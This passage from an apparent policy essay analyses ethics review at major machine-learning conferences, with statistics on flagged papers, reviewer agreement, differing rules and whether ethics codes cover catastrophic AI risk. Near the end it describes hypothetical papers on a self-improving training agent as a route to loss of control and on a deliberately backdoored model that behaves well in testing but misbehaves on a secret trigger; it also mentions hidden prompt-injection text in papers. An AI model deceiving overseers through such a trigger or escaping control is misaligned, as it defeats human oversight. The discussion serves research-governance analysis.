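| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 |
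| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| "I don't know" | – | 38 | – |
| No area given | – | 80 | – |
| Flagged papers | 265 | 362 | 395 |

The 2023 chairs wrote that reviewers had flagged concerns about bias at nearly triple the rate of the year before. This somewhat overstates the increase, because they calculated the 2023 percentages using the 2022 total of 362. With the correct total of 395, the share rose from 13% to 31%, about 2.4 times the 2022 share. The form also changed. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without naming an area, or tick "I don't know", but in 2023 they had to choose at least one specific area. Some of the new bias flags would probably have been blank flags a year earlier.

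The same chairs were "heartened" that reviewers flagged fewer dataset papers (107, down from 112 by their own count) although submissions to that track had more than doubled. They took this as a sign that the research community was taking ethics more seriously. A simpler explanation, at least for the main track, is that reviewers submit fewer empty flags when they have to name a problem. The trend also reversed in 2024, when reviewers flagged 958 papers, nearly twice as many as in 2023, according to the fact sheet from NeurIPS (2024). That increase probably doesn't mean that researchers became careless about ethics within a year. The flag rate depends on the wording of the form, the guidance and the mood of reviewers at least as much as on the papers.

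Organizers have reported less over time about outcomes, the most useful part of the record. The 2023 post and the 2024 fact sheet do not include the number of flagged papers that the conference rejected or conditionally accepted. The official consequences of a breach, the third of the five conditions, are therefore known only for the first two years.

### Who raises the flag

In 2021, 97% of the flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer, and eight had flags from two or more. Several reviewers read each paper, so in nearly every case the others had read the same text and not flagged it.

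Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers because they did not like them, for example because the results were badly presented. Others flagged plagiarism, which the organizers had listed on the form by mistake, although it was not a matter for ethics reviewers. In 2022, reviewers gave no category for 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track, so the ethics chairs had to read all 115 to work out what the reviewers might have meant. They found no apparent problem in 103, about a quarter of the main track's flagged papers that year. Reviewers did not have to explain their flags, and some said they did not understand what the flag was for.

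Mistaken flags also make it hard to interpret the outcomes of flagged papers. In 2021 the conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, against 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29%, against 20% overall. Only one of the rejections was officially on ethical grounds. If reviewers tend to flag papers they already think are weak, flagged papers would do worse even if the ethics reviews had no effect.

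The ethics reviewers did not always agree with each other either. For 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer ticked a box saying there was no ethical issue. In 58% of those cases the second reviewer ticked it too, and in 42% the second reviewer saw an issue. Multiplying these out gives the following picture for the 202 papers:

- Both reviewers saw no issue in about 35% of the papers.
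- They disagreed on about 26%.
- Both saw an issue in about 39%.

The ethics reviewers agreed on roughly three papers in four. Two people ticking the box at random, equally often, would have agreed on about half. This is moderate agreement, and noticeably better than the technical reviewers' agreement on which papers to flag, but the ethics reviewers had an easier task because somebody had already pointed to a possible problem.

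The figures on whether authors had acknowledged the problem are harder to trust. At least one ethics reviewer saw an issue in only about 65% of the same papers, but for 82%, at least one reported that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. Some reviewers must have reported both that a paper had no issue and that its authors had failed to acknowledge it.

### The consistency experiment

In 2021 the program chairs also tested the reliability of reviewing in general by assigning each of 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers.

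Suppose that the committees had picked papers to flag at random. Each paper would then have had a 23 in 882 chance of a flag from the first committee and a 22 in 882 chance from the second, and the expected overlap would have been

882 × (23/882) × (22/882) = 506/882 ≈ 0.6 papers.

The two committees flagged about five times as many papers in common as random flagging would predict. Random flagging would produce three or more shared papers only about 2% of the time, so the flags carry some information about the papers, but not very much. The second committee flagged three (13%) of the 23 papers that the first had flagged, and the first flagged 14% of those that the second had flagged. An author whose paper was flagged could reasonably say that another set of reviewers would probably not have flagged it. Because the numbers are small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3%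 to about 34%.

The overlap between the two committees' flags can be used to make a rough estimate of how many problematic papers both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. If every flag were correct and every problematic paper were equally easy to spot, about 169 of the 882 papers (23 × 22 / 3) would be problematic. Together, the committees would have found 42 of these and missed the other three quarters.

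This calculation fails because false positives inflate the estimate. A mistaken flag adds to one committee's count, the 23 or the 22, but rarely to the three papers flagged by both, because two committees will seldom make the same mistake about the same paper. If 35% of flags were false, the share of papers in which both ethics reviewers saw no issue, each committee would have had about 14 or 15 genuine flags and the estimate would drop to around 70. If a flag counted as genuine only when both ethics reviewers saw an issue, the estimate would drop to about 26, and the committees would have found more than half of the problematic papers.

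The estimate is also too low in one respect, because both committees would miss papers with problems that are hard for any machine learning researcher to see. Only three papers were flagged by both committees, and nobody independently checked the 840 that neither flagged, so the experiment cannot settle how much ethics review misses. It does show that the second of the five conditions, that people notice breaches, held only weakly in 2021.

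### Withdrawn datasets and keyword searches

Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures. They found papers that still used these datasets and that nobody had flagged. Other searches found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. The 2022 chairs ran similar searches with terms such as "facial recognition".

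In 2022 NeurIPS added a list of withdrawn datasets to its guidelines so that authors and reviewers could check whether a dataset was on it. Under the 2026 Code of Ethics, authors should confirm with the creators that a dataset is still available, and should not use one that the creators have taken down except to audit or criticize it. Because datasets have names, a search program can apply this rule as easily as a reviewer can.

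The searches work only when a problem comes with a telltale word, such as the name of a dataset or "face recognition". A paper that makes all kinds of models cheaper to train has no such word, and a search for "training" would return most of the conference's papers.

Bengio and colleagues recommended a systematic automated search early in the process, so that the conference would not have to depend on reviewers. In its account of ethics review for 2026, NeurIPS mentions only flags from reviewers and area chairs, though the organizers may run searches without announcing them.

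### More papers and tired reviewers

Submissions to the main track grew about 2.3 times, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The number of ethics reviewers grew even faster, from 105 in 2021 to 641 in 2025. If reviewers flagged papers in 2025 at the 2024 rate, about 1,200 papers needed ethics review. With two reviews per paper, each ethics reviewer would have had fewer than four, within the limit of five. The conference apparently has enough ethics reviewers for the papers that reviewers flag. The quality of the ethics reviews is less certain, because ethics reviewers told the 2021 organizers that the pointers in the checklist were not enough and that they had to read whole papers in a short time.

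The first step, where general reviewers decide what to flag, is the weaker one. In its account of the 2025 process, NeurIPS describes recruiting more first-time area chairs and assigning papers on subjects with few experienced reviewers. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. Reviewers who are tired of arguing have a good reason not to flag ethics concerns, because a flag starts another argument. When it announced its responsible reviewing initiative, NeurIPS (2025) warned that late reviews, low-quality reviews and poor communication threatened the conference's long-term sustainability.

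Nobody has measured whether the workload causes reviewers to miss ethical problems. The flag rate rose from 3.8% to 5.5% in 2024 while submissions grew by almost a third, which gives little support to the idea that reviewers flag fewer papers when they have more to review. However, the rise could include more mistaken flags. To measure the effect of workload, NeurIPS would have to repeat the two-committee comparison, preferably with ethics reviewers reading a random sample of the papers that neither committee flagged.

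NeurIPS penalizes reviewers for negligence and lateness, but not for overlooking an ethical problem. In 2025 it rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, whereas in 2021 it rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds. Under the 2026 rules, reviewers who file late temporarily lose access to the reviews of their own papers, and those who file a placeholder and don't fix it risk having their papers rejected. A fair penalty for overlooking ethical problems would be hard to design while two committees reading the same paper so rarely both flag it.

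## How the rules differ between NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and CVPR

ICML, ICLR and CVPR have published their own rules for 2026, with noticeably different expectations of authors. ACL shares its reviewing with sister conferences through ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which reviews a paper before its authors "commit" it to a particular conference. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) explains which papers ARR's reviewers should flag, and ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* describes the process for 2025. The ACL column below is based on these two documents, so it may miss more recent changes.

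| | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR | ACL | CVPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must authors write? | A checklist with a justification for every answer | An impact statement, though a stock sentence often suffices | An acknowledgment of the code of ethics; a statement is optional | A checklist; an ethics section is optional | Nothing on social harms, but an account of approval or consent for new data about people |
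| Who can flag? | Reviewers and area chairs | Reviewers and area chairs | Reviewers, on a form that comes with every review | Reviewers and action editors (ARR's area chairs), with a written reason | Reviewers |
| Who examines the flag? | Ethics reviewers | Ethics reviewers | The area chair, program chairs and an ethics board | Ethics chairs, who send a minority to ethics reviewers | An ethics committee |
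| Who decides? | The program committee | The program committee | The program committee, with the ethics board | The program committee | The program chairs |
| Can ethics alone sink a paper? | Yes, for gross violations | Yes, in extreme cases | Yes, if the work violates the code | Yes, and ethics reviewers can recommend it | Yes, in exceptional cases |
| Are reviews public? | For accepted papers, but ethics reviews only if the authors agree | For accepted papers; other authors can choose | For all papers, including rejected and withdrawn ones | The flagging guidelines do not cover this | Never |

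### What authors have to write

ICML is the only one of the five that still requires a section on social consequences. Its call for papers repeats the wording of the 2020 NeurIPS requirement, and the section again does not count towards the page limit. Authors may fill the section by copying a sentence ICML supplies, which says that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The sentence is meant for papers with only the familiar consequences of advancing machine learning, but authors decide whether theirs qualifies. ICML warns that ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone later flags the paper, which gives authors some reason to write more when their work is risky.

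ICLR requires authors to read its code of ethics and acknowledge it when they submit. It encourages those who see a possible ethical problem to add a statement of up to one page, which doesn't count toward the page limit, and tells everyone else that they don't need one. The rules for ICLR 2027, whose submissions closed in September 2026, keep the ethics statement optional but require a statement on the authors' use of AI tools.

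CVPR invites authors to think about harms. It concedes in its instructions to reviewers that its community has emphasized negative impacts less than other AI communities have, and says it wants to raise awareness "without introducing a formal policy (yet)". Reviewers should give credit for a meaningful discussion of harms, but may not reject a paper solely because it lacks one.

Judging by the drop at NeurIPS after its section became voluntary, I expect few ICLR and CVPR papers to discuss harm. I expect every ICML paper to include a statement, with many using the stock sentence.

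### Who reads a flagged paper

ICLR has the simplest way of asking reviewers about ethics. According to its reviewer guide, every reviewer completes a short report that asks whether the paper might violate the code of ethics and, if so, why. By contrast, NeurIPS received over a hundred ethics flags with no category in 2022. If someone objects to a paper, ICLR authors can upload a revised version during the public discussion and fix the problem before the decision. NeurIPS and ICML authors can only promise changes, and CVPR authors get a one-page reply.

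ICML formally has the same ethics review process as NeurIPS, but far fewer ethics reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026), which reports an experiment run with the ICML 2026 organizers, gives totals of 24,661 submissions and 56 ethics reviewers. That is one ethics reviewer for every 440 submissions, compared with one for every 34 at NeurIPS in 2025. At the 2024 NeurIPS flagging rate of 5.5%, ICML's reviewers would have flagged about 1,360 papers, or 24 per ethics reviewer even if each paper received only one ethics review. Either ICML's reviewers flag papers much less often, or someone discards most flags early, or the ethics reviewers read very quickly.

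ACL's process is designed to discard most ethics flags early. Standing ethics chairs read each flag first and reserve full review for the papers that seem to need it. Under the 2025 handbook, the chairs aim to finish this screening within 48 hours, keep at least 150 active ethics reviewers, and assign two of them to each paper where possible. They then send their recommendations to the program chairs and area chairs.

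NAACL, ACL's sister conference for North America, set the pattern in 2021. Its ethics chairs received 156 flagged papers across three tracks, including 143 of the 1,797 in the main track (8%). They removed the spurious flags and sent 113 papers to a committee of 38 reviewers from 22 countries, none of whom read a paper from their own country. For the 30 papers still in contention after that, the chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four on ethical grounds. Authors with conditional acceptances had to satisfy the chairs before the final deadline or lose their place.

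Since then, the chairs have sent a much smaller share of flagged papers to full ethics review, down from 72% at NAACL 2021 to 19% (75 of 391) at ACL 2024. One cause is careless flagging. Alikhani and Prabhakaran write that a "huge majority" of flags had a blank justification or one like "No ethical concerns". Another is that ARR has narrowed the grounds for full review. A missing ethics section does not qualify, and neither does a consent or copyright problem that the reviewer has already identified, because the reviewer can raise it with the authors.

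In a full ARR ethics review, reviewers look for issues that pose "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of research on language. A paper that follows common practice in the field will therefore tend to pass. This sensibly protects authors from rules invented after the fact, but it upholds existing norms and gives reviewers little room to establish new ones.

### What happened to ACL's flagged papers

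ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) give one of the fullest accounts of ethics review outcomes from any of these conferences. Of the 75 papers that needed a full review, about 20 were desk-rejected or withdrawn, and 56 appear to have received a verdict. One ethics reviewer and one chair examined each remaining paper. They found no issues in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27 (26 in the breakdown of outcomes), and recommended rejecting four.

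Because ARR reviews papers before authors choose a conference, only some of these papers ever reached ACL's program committee.

| Ethics verdict | Papers | Committed to ACL | Rejected | Accepted to Findings | Accepted to main conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for rejection | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Serious issues | 26 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Minor issues | 24 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Findings is ACL's second tier of publication. The committee accepted three of the seven papers with serious issues after considering the authors' replies and the senior area chairs' recommendations. The ethics chairs repeated their concerns to the authors. The committee also accepted 12 of the 19 papers with minor issues. There are too few papers to conclude that serious issues lower the chance of acceptance, and nobody separated the ethical objections from the technical ones.

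The ethics chairs complained that they had to manage much of the process outside ARR's software. They also asked future conferences to tell ethics chairs which papers were accepted. Unless a committee routinely gets this information, it can hardly know whether its advice works.

### Where the conferences do punish

Conferences handle breaches of research integrity differently. At ICML, a reviewer who suspects plagiarism, fraud, collusion or prompt injection (hidden text meant to manipulate an AI system that reads the paper) reports it on the same form as other ethical concerns. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, these reports bypass the ethics reviewers and go straight to the program chairs, who can reject the paper. This spares ethics reviewers the plagiarism cases that NeurIPS sent them in 2021.

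In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on using large language models (LLMs). ICLR (2026) desk-rejected every paper with confirmed invented references, after at least three people had checked each suspect paper. ICLR (2025) also treats very poor reviews with false claims or invented references as violations of its code of ethics, and may reject the reviewer's own papers for them.

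Official rejections on ethical grounds are rare by comparison, but program chairs are prepared to punish hundreds of people in one year for conduct that damages the conference and that they can prove. ICML caught its offenders partly with hidden instructions aimed at language models, a fairly clear test, but it probably caught a minority. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers whom ICML had barred from using LLMs admitted to using one.

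ICML also keeps a list of people who have violated its peer-review ethics, for example by colluding with a reviewer, and may share it with other conferences that ask. It has announced nothing similar for authors whose research harms someone.

### How the rules spread by copying

The conferences' rules descend from two main families of documents.

ICML adapted its guidelines from the NeurIPS Code of Ethics and still sends authors to a post about the 2020 NeurIPS impact statement for advice. CVPR based its rules on the guidelines NeurIPS issued in 2021, and the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) adapted CVPR's. At the start of its 2026 guidelines, ECCV traces them back through ECCV 2024, CVPR 2024 and CVPR 2022 to NeurIPS 2021.

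The second family goes back to the code of the Association for Computing Machinery. ACL's parent association adopted that code outright in March 2020. ICLR drew on it and on British and European codes of research integrity for its own code. In February 2026 the organizers of ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining, drafted a code inspired by ICLR's (ECML PKDD, *Ethics*, 2026).

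CVPR and ICML both changed the rules they took from NeurIPS. CVPR kept the 2021 guidelines but left out the accompanying checklist, so authors were not required to answer its questions. ICML kept most of the NeurIPS categories but weakened at least one of them. NeurIPS bans work meant to make weapons more lethal, while ICML lists weapons as an application whose risks authors should discuss thoughtfully. However, ICML refers readers to the NeurIPS code for details, so a reviewer could still apply the stricter rule. ICML's research guidelines also omit the NeurIPS penalties of withdrawing a published paper and informing the authors' employers.

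Some conferences that copied another's guidelines also added rules, usually for legal reasons. By 2025 ICML had added a passage on the EU AI Act, and its 2026 guidelines list the practices that the Act bans. ECCV's guidelines include the rules of its publisher, Springer Nature, on informed consent and pictures of people, and papers that break them may be removed from the proceedings. Both additions came from outside rules rather than the machine learning community's own idea of good conduct, so they are examples of what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive pressure.

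CVPR and ECCV still use versions of the 2021 NeurIPS guidelines, which NeurIPS has since abandoned. The 2024 CVPR guidelines list seven questions about harm, from weapons to deception, and the 2026 editions of both conferences repeat them almost word for word. ICLR promised to review its code regularly, at first every year, but the last review listed in the code is still from August 2020. A conference that borrows the code now adopts a set of concerns from before language models became consumer products.

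As the evidence on imitation would suggest, organizers readily copy other conferences' questions and categories, but the requirement to answer and the penalty for a bad answer are the parts most easily lost.

### One paper at five conferences

Suppose a team downloads two million portraits from a photo-sharing site without asking the people in them, trains a model to generate realistic faces, and plans to release both the model and the photographs.

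At NeurIPS, the team must state in the checklist that its work conforms to the conference's code of ethics, or explain why it doesn't, and say whether the paper discusses social harms. A reviewer could flag the paper under privacy and consent or under deception. Two ethics reviewers might then ask for a discussion of fake profiles and perhaps for limits on releasing the photographs.

ICML's stock sentence for impact statements would not be enough, because photographs are normally under copyright and ICML expects authors who use copyrighted material to address this in the statement. A reviewer might also notice that the EU AI Act bans systems that build facial recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of images. The ban probably does not apply, because a generator is not a recognition database, but the resemblance makes a reviewer more likely to flag the paper for legal compliance.

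ICLR has the strictest text on consent and one of the weakest disclosure rules. The team does not have to mention the photographs, but under the code it has acknowledged, researchers should go beyond what the law requires and take precautions against data collected without consent. Reviewers do raise such points. In *ICLR 2025 Townhall*, an unofficial account of the conference's town hall, the forum user root (2025) wrote that the legality of data was the biggest ethical concern that year, with 38 flagged cases. Anyone logged in to the review site can also comment publicly under their own name, so in principle one of the people in the photographs could object.

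ACL would only consider the paper if it involved language, for example by presenting a model that draws a face from a written description. A reviewer who objects only to the missing consent should raise it with the authors directly, so the paper might never reach an ethics reviewer. The plan to release the photographs makes ethics review more likely, because NAACL's chairs were more concerned about scraping new data to distribute it than about reusing scraped data without passing it on.

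This paper would most naturally go to CVPR, which expects the team to account for its data. If an institutional review board has approved the collection, one sentence saying so is enough. Otherwise the team should explain how it got the photographs and whether it obtained consent, or why it could not get consent. Reviewers are supposed to report glaring problems to the area chairs and program chairs rather than deal with them themselves. The team does not have to discuss what people could do with fake faces, even though one of CVPR's seven questions concerns the impersonation of public figures.

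CVPR places most of the obligation to address consent on the team that first collects a dataset. If a second team later uses the same photographs of people to train a better generator, CVPR encourages it to check whether those people consented but does not require it, and tells reviewers not to penalize a paper that doesn't discuss the matter. Reusing the photographs doesn't change whether the people in them consented. If the dataset's creators withdraw it, CVPR's rules against withdrawn data apply to later teams.

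ECCV's publisher asks for a statement, where appropriate, that participants gave informed consent. A team that scraped photographs of two million strangers could not truthfully make that statement, so it would have to argue that the people in the photographs are not study participants.

### Choosing a lenient venue

These differences give authors with an ethically contentious paper a reason to choose where they submit it. The risk of rejection on ethical grounds is low at all five conferences, so how much authors must disclose and who will see the objections matter more. A team that expects objections has the most reason to avoid ICLR, which keeps the paper and its reviews online under the authors' names even if they withdraw it. The reviewer guide does not make clear whether the answers to the two ethics questions are published too. CVPR is safer because it never publishes reviews.

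Authors can also quickly resubmit a rejected paper to another conference. ICLR announced its 2026 decisions on January 22, and ICML's deadlines were January 23 for abstracts and January 28 for full papers. ICLR explicitly allows authors to submit a rejected paper elsewhere "modified or not". ICML's reviewers would not normally know of any earlier objection, because they review without authors' names and must not look for them. This protects authors from prejudice, but it also means that the fourth of the five conditions, that the consequences follow the work elsewhere, mostly fails between these two conferences, even though ICLR keeps a public record.

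The conferences' own reports don't show whether authors choose venues this way. The closest thing to evidence comes from ACL, where authors committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor ethical issues but only seven of the 26 with serious issues. This gap is too large to put down to chance. Some authors may have taken their papers to a conference outside ARR that asked fewer questions, while others may have revised them for a later cycle or given up. Papers with serious ethical problems may also have had worse technical reviews. ACL did not report where the uncommitted papers went.

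I suspect that ethics rules affect where most authors submit less than the paper's subject, the next deadline and the chance of acceptance do, since few authors have had reason to fear an ethics review enough to avoid it. ICLR's archive could be used to test this. A researcher could match ICLR papers whose public reviews raise an ethical objection with papers that had similar scores and no objection, then compare where each group was later published and check whether the authors had fixed the ethical problems by then.

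## Whether the codes of ethics cover catastrophic risk

To flag a paper, a reviewer needs a rule that the paper breaks, and most of those rules are in the conferences' codes of ethics. NeurIPS released a first draft of its code in 2022 and adopted the code in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023) called it an initial version that would "evolve over time" to better reflect the community's norms and values. NeurIPS would therefore probably add a clause about AI that escapes human control only once much of the community wanted one.

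So far the clauses on harm have barely changed. NeurIPS keeps an undated copy of the code on its website, and its Safety and Security clauses match the 2026 handbook word for word. The handbook version is more explicit about the traits that researchers should not use surveillance to predict, and it adds penalties. One penalty is to inform the home institutions of the "colluding parties", although writing a harmful paper need not involve collusion. The same words appear in the handbook's rule against authors and reviewers who secretly arrange favorable reviews, so the organizers seem to have copied the penalties from there.

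### What the NeurIPS code covers

The 2026 NeurIPS code has separate clauses on discrimination, bias and surveillance. The clauses below are more closely related to large-scale harm.

| Clause | What researchers should do | Harms it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Consider "foreseeable situations" in which people could come to harm | Injury or death through direct use, side effects or misuse |
| Security | Consider the risk and, if there is one, recommend or take steps against it | Security holes, and serious accidents in deployed applications |
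| Deception and harassment | Disclose whether the method could help | Fraud, impersonation of public figures, political manipulation, hate speech |
| Environment | Consider the effect | Fossil fuel extraction, rising consumption, greenhouse gases |
| Human rights | Avoid illegal activity (NeurIPS prohibits papers that build on it) and work that could deny people their rights (NeurIPS strongly discourages it) | Loss of privacy, liberty, health, security and other rights |
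| Release of models | Add safeguards to models with a high risk of misuse | Misuse by people who obtain the model |

The code does not mention superintelligence or loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

A reviewer could still cite the Safety clause, which covers deaths from side effects, because an AI system that its developers cannot stop might kill people. But the clause concerns technology that "can be used to harm, injure or kill people", which suggests a person using a tool. If a system pursues a goal that nobody gave it, nobody is using it in the ordinary sense. The authors could also reply that the danger is not foreseeable from their paper, and a reviewer would struggle to prove otherwise. The Security clause comes closer because it covers accidents, which can happen without anyone intending harm. However, it covers applications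 "when deployed in real world environments", so it excludes accidents during training or internal testing.

Codes of ethics have to be general, and a danger isn't permitted just because a code omits it. But the drafters named the dangers they had in mind, including some as specific as fossil fuel extraction and hate speech, and the categories on the reviewers' form largely follow the same list. A tired reviewer will probably look for a category that fits and move on if there isn't one.

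*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists four sources of risk: malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents in careless organizations, and rogue AIs that their makers cannot control. The code covers malicious use fairly well, through the Safety, Deception and release clauses, and covers accidents in part. It has almost nothing on races, which no single paper causes, or on rogue AIs.

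### The weapons clause

NeurIPS refuses one kind of research because of its purpose, namely research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Researchers can usually answer the code's other concerns by discussing the harm or adding a safeguard, but no discussion is enough to satisfy the weapons clause. The clause is therefore the closest existing precedent for refusing work towards an uncontrolled superintelligence.

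The clause applies only to papers, so an engineer at a missile manufacturer can submit a paper on image compression, and a university group can take money from a defense ministry. It also covers only lethality, so research that makes weapons cheaper, harder to detect or less dependent on a human operator is not clearly excluded. Because of the word "primary", a method with a military use is allowed if its authors can present that use as one among several. The AI for Peace Workshop drew attention to another gap, the adaptation of machine learning for military purposes "potentially without the researchers' knowledge or consent", which a test of the authors' purpose cannot catch.

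NeurIPS does not explain how reviewers should establish a paper's primary goal. The handbook's example, a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, covers cases where authors admit their purpose. In other cases, reviewers have only the text and the experiments, because submissions omit names and acknowledgments. Authors disclose their funders and financial interests only in the final version, after acceptance, so the best outside evidence of a military purpose is not available until the decision has been made. NeurIPS could still act on that evidence, because it reserves the right to investigate and withdraw published papers.

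There seems to be no public record of a rejection under the clause. The official rejections on ethical grounds that NeurIPS has reported date from 2020 and 2021, before the code existed. A later rejection could easily go unnoticed, because reviewers report clear violations directly to the area chair, and reviews of rejected papers stay private unless the authors release them. Weapons researchers may also read the clause and submit elsewhere, or may never have considered NeurIPS.

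As a precedent, the clause shows that organizers of a leading machine learning conference are willing to write rules that refuse work based on its purpose, but not that they can enforce such rules against authors who describe their purpose differently. The clause was also probably easy to adopt, since few NeurIPS authors appear to build weapons. Many more do general capability work, which improves AI systems across many tasks without a single use in mind.

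### The ACM and ICLR codes

The ACM addressed its 2018 code to everyone who works in computing, and some conferences rely on it instead of writing their own. ACM FAccT (2026), the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, bases its ethics review on the code and gives reviewers a list of concerns that includes warfare and "dangerous materials and practices". Reviewers only say whether a paper needs expert attention, without having to prove a violation, and the program chairs confirm the concern before they recruit additional reviewers.

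Two passages in the ACM code go further than anything in the NeurIPS code. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, one of them requires that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". That comes close to a rule about loss of control, because an AI system has unpredictable risks if its developers cannot predict or direct its behavior. But the rule applies to deployment, so it does not cover publishing a paper.

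The second passage concerns people who see a danger at work. Under the ACM code, they may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing about it, though the drafters warn that careless reporting can also do harm. This applies to employees of frontier labs as much as to professors, whereas a conference rule about papers could not cover those employees if their lab never submits the work.

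While the ACM was drafting the code, members asked for explicit rules on artificial intelligence. The task force in charge explained in Communications of the ACM that it declined because it thought people could derive such duties from the general principles. Its example was that people working in AI should analyze in advance the potential impacts of "self-mutating code", which is very like self-improving AI. It preferred to put specific guidance in supporting materials, which are easier to change than a code. That is sensible for a code covering all of computing, but it leaves a reviewer who objects to a self-improving system to derive the duty from the general principles and persuade an area chair to accept it.

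The task force also kept enforcement out of the code, reasoning that the ACM can discipline only its own members and control only its own events. The ACM can expel a member who violates the code, but researchers can have a career in machine learning without joining.

The ICLR code takes several duties from the ACM code almost word for word. Researchers should carefully analyze the "emergent properties of systems", meaning abilities or behavior that nobody designed. They have to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and they should fully disclose a system's capabilities and problems to anyone who may deploy it. If harm is an intentional part of a system, they must make sure the harm is ethically justified. Reviewers therefore have more grounds to raise loss of control under the ICLR code than under the NeurIPS code.

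However, ICLR did not copy the passage on whistleblowing or the rule against deploying unpredictable systems, although a machine learning conference seems to need that rule more than computing in general does. ICLR's code does list the Asilomar AI Principles among the documents that informed it. Those principles, which a conference of AI researchers drew up in 2017, cover superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better versions of themselves), so the drafters had these subjects in front of them but did not include them in the code.

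Reviewers who cited the clause on emergent properties might have had little effect either. In its 2023 ethics review, ICLR sent papers on large language models and other models with potential biases to its ethics committee only if the authors had deployed the model or it did immediate harm. The program chairs handled the rest. So the ethics committee, which had the relevant expertise, would not normally have seen a paper about a powerful model that was still in the laboratory.

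Journals can be equally wary of distant risks. TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) expects authors to discuss the consequences of their work "while avoiding excessive speculation". The instruction is reasonable, since the 2020 impact statements contained a lot of guesswork. But losing control of a superintelligence has not happened yet, so an author can dismiss any discussion of it as speculative.

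### Four papers under the codes

How much the wording matters depends on the paper. The following four are hypothetical, and run from the clearest case to the hardest.

In the first case, a team submits an autonomous targeting system that lets a drone find vehicles and choose which to attack without asking an operator. At NeurIPS, a reviewer could cite the weapons clause, the handbook's example and the Safety clause. The team could answer that their primary goal is accuracy and that a drone that makes fewer mistakes kills fewer bystanders. Even *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), which criticizes such weapons, analyzes a scenario in which they comply with basic military ethics and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war. But a weapon that misses less often is also more lethal to the people it is aimed at.

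The result would probably depend on what the team measured. If the paper reports the share of targets destroyed, the reviewer's objection should succeed. If the team trained the same network on aerial photographs and reports how accurately it detects vehicles, the paper looks like ordinary computer vision, and a reviewer could at most ask for a discussion of misuse. At ICLR the authors would have to justify the harm, and could appeal to self-defense or a just war, the exceptions the ACM task force had in mind when it revised its clause on harm. At ICML they would need only a thoughtful discussion of the risks.

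The second team has trained a model on viral genomes that can propose changes to a virus, and wants to publish the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and retrain it. A reviewer could cite the Safety clause, which covers misuse, and the release clause, which requires safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. The code's reading list also includes an article on the dual use of AI in drug discovery.

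The authors could cite the code in reply. Under it, researchers releasing a model should make accessible the information outsiders need to understand and scrutinize it, including weights. The authors could also promise to make users accept a code of conduct before downloading the model, a safeguard that the release clause gives as an example. Such a promise would do little to stop someone who intends to make a weapon, and users can often remove an open model's safeguards by retraining it. Still, the code gives NeurIPS reviewers a basis for negotiation. They can ask the team to limit access to vetted laboratories or to remove dangerous viruses from the training data, and an area chair would understand why. The code can therefore be applied to catastrophic misuse by people, as opposed to loss of control.

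In the third paper, an agent built on a language model edits the program that trains the model, runs it, keeps the changes that raise the test score and starts again with the improved model. This is a small-scale form of recursive self-improvement, one of the routes by which researchers fear AI could escape human control. A NeurIPS reviewer has little in the code of ethics to cite, because the work's direct application is a better training program, which harms no one. The Environment clause fits best, because such agents use a lot of computing power, but electricity use is not the main concern.

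At ICLR the reviewer could demand an analysis of emergent properties. At a venue that follows the ACM code, such as ACL, the reviewer of a paper on language agents could also cite the rule on systems with unpredictable risks. The authors could answer that they ran everything on a small model in an isolated environment, deployed nothing, and gained a few percent, and that researchers have automated parts of model training for years. All of this may be true, but authors could say roughly the same about every intermediate step. ACL's ethics reviewers look for harm beyond the field's current norms, so they would have another reason to let the paper pass if other groups were publishing similar agents. ICML gives authors an explicit exemption for speculative risks of general-purpose methods.

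The fourth team deliberately trains a deceptive model that behaves well during testing but misbehaves when it sees a secret signal, then tries methods for detecting the deception. Such work could help people keep control of AI, yet reviewers can find far more grounds in the codes for objecting to it than to the self-improving agents. They could cite the clause on deception, the possibility of misuse, and, at ICLR, the requirement to justify intentional harm. A search of submissions for suspicious words might also flag it.

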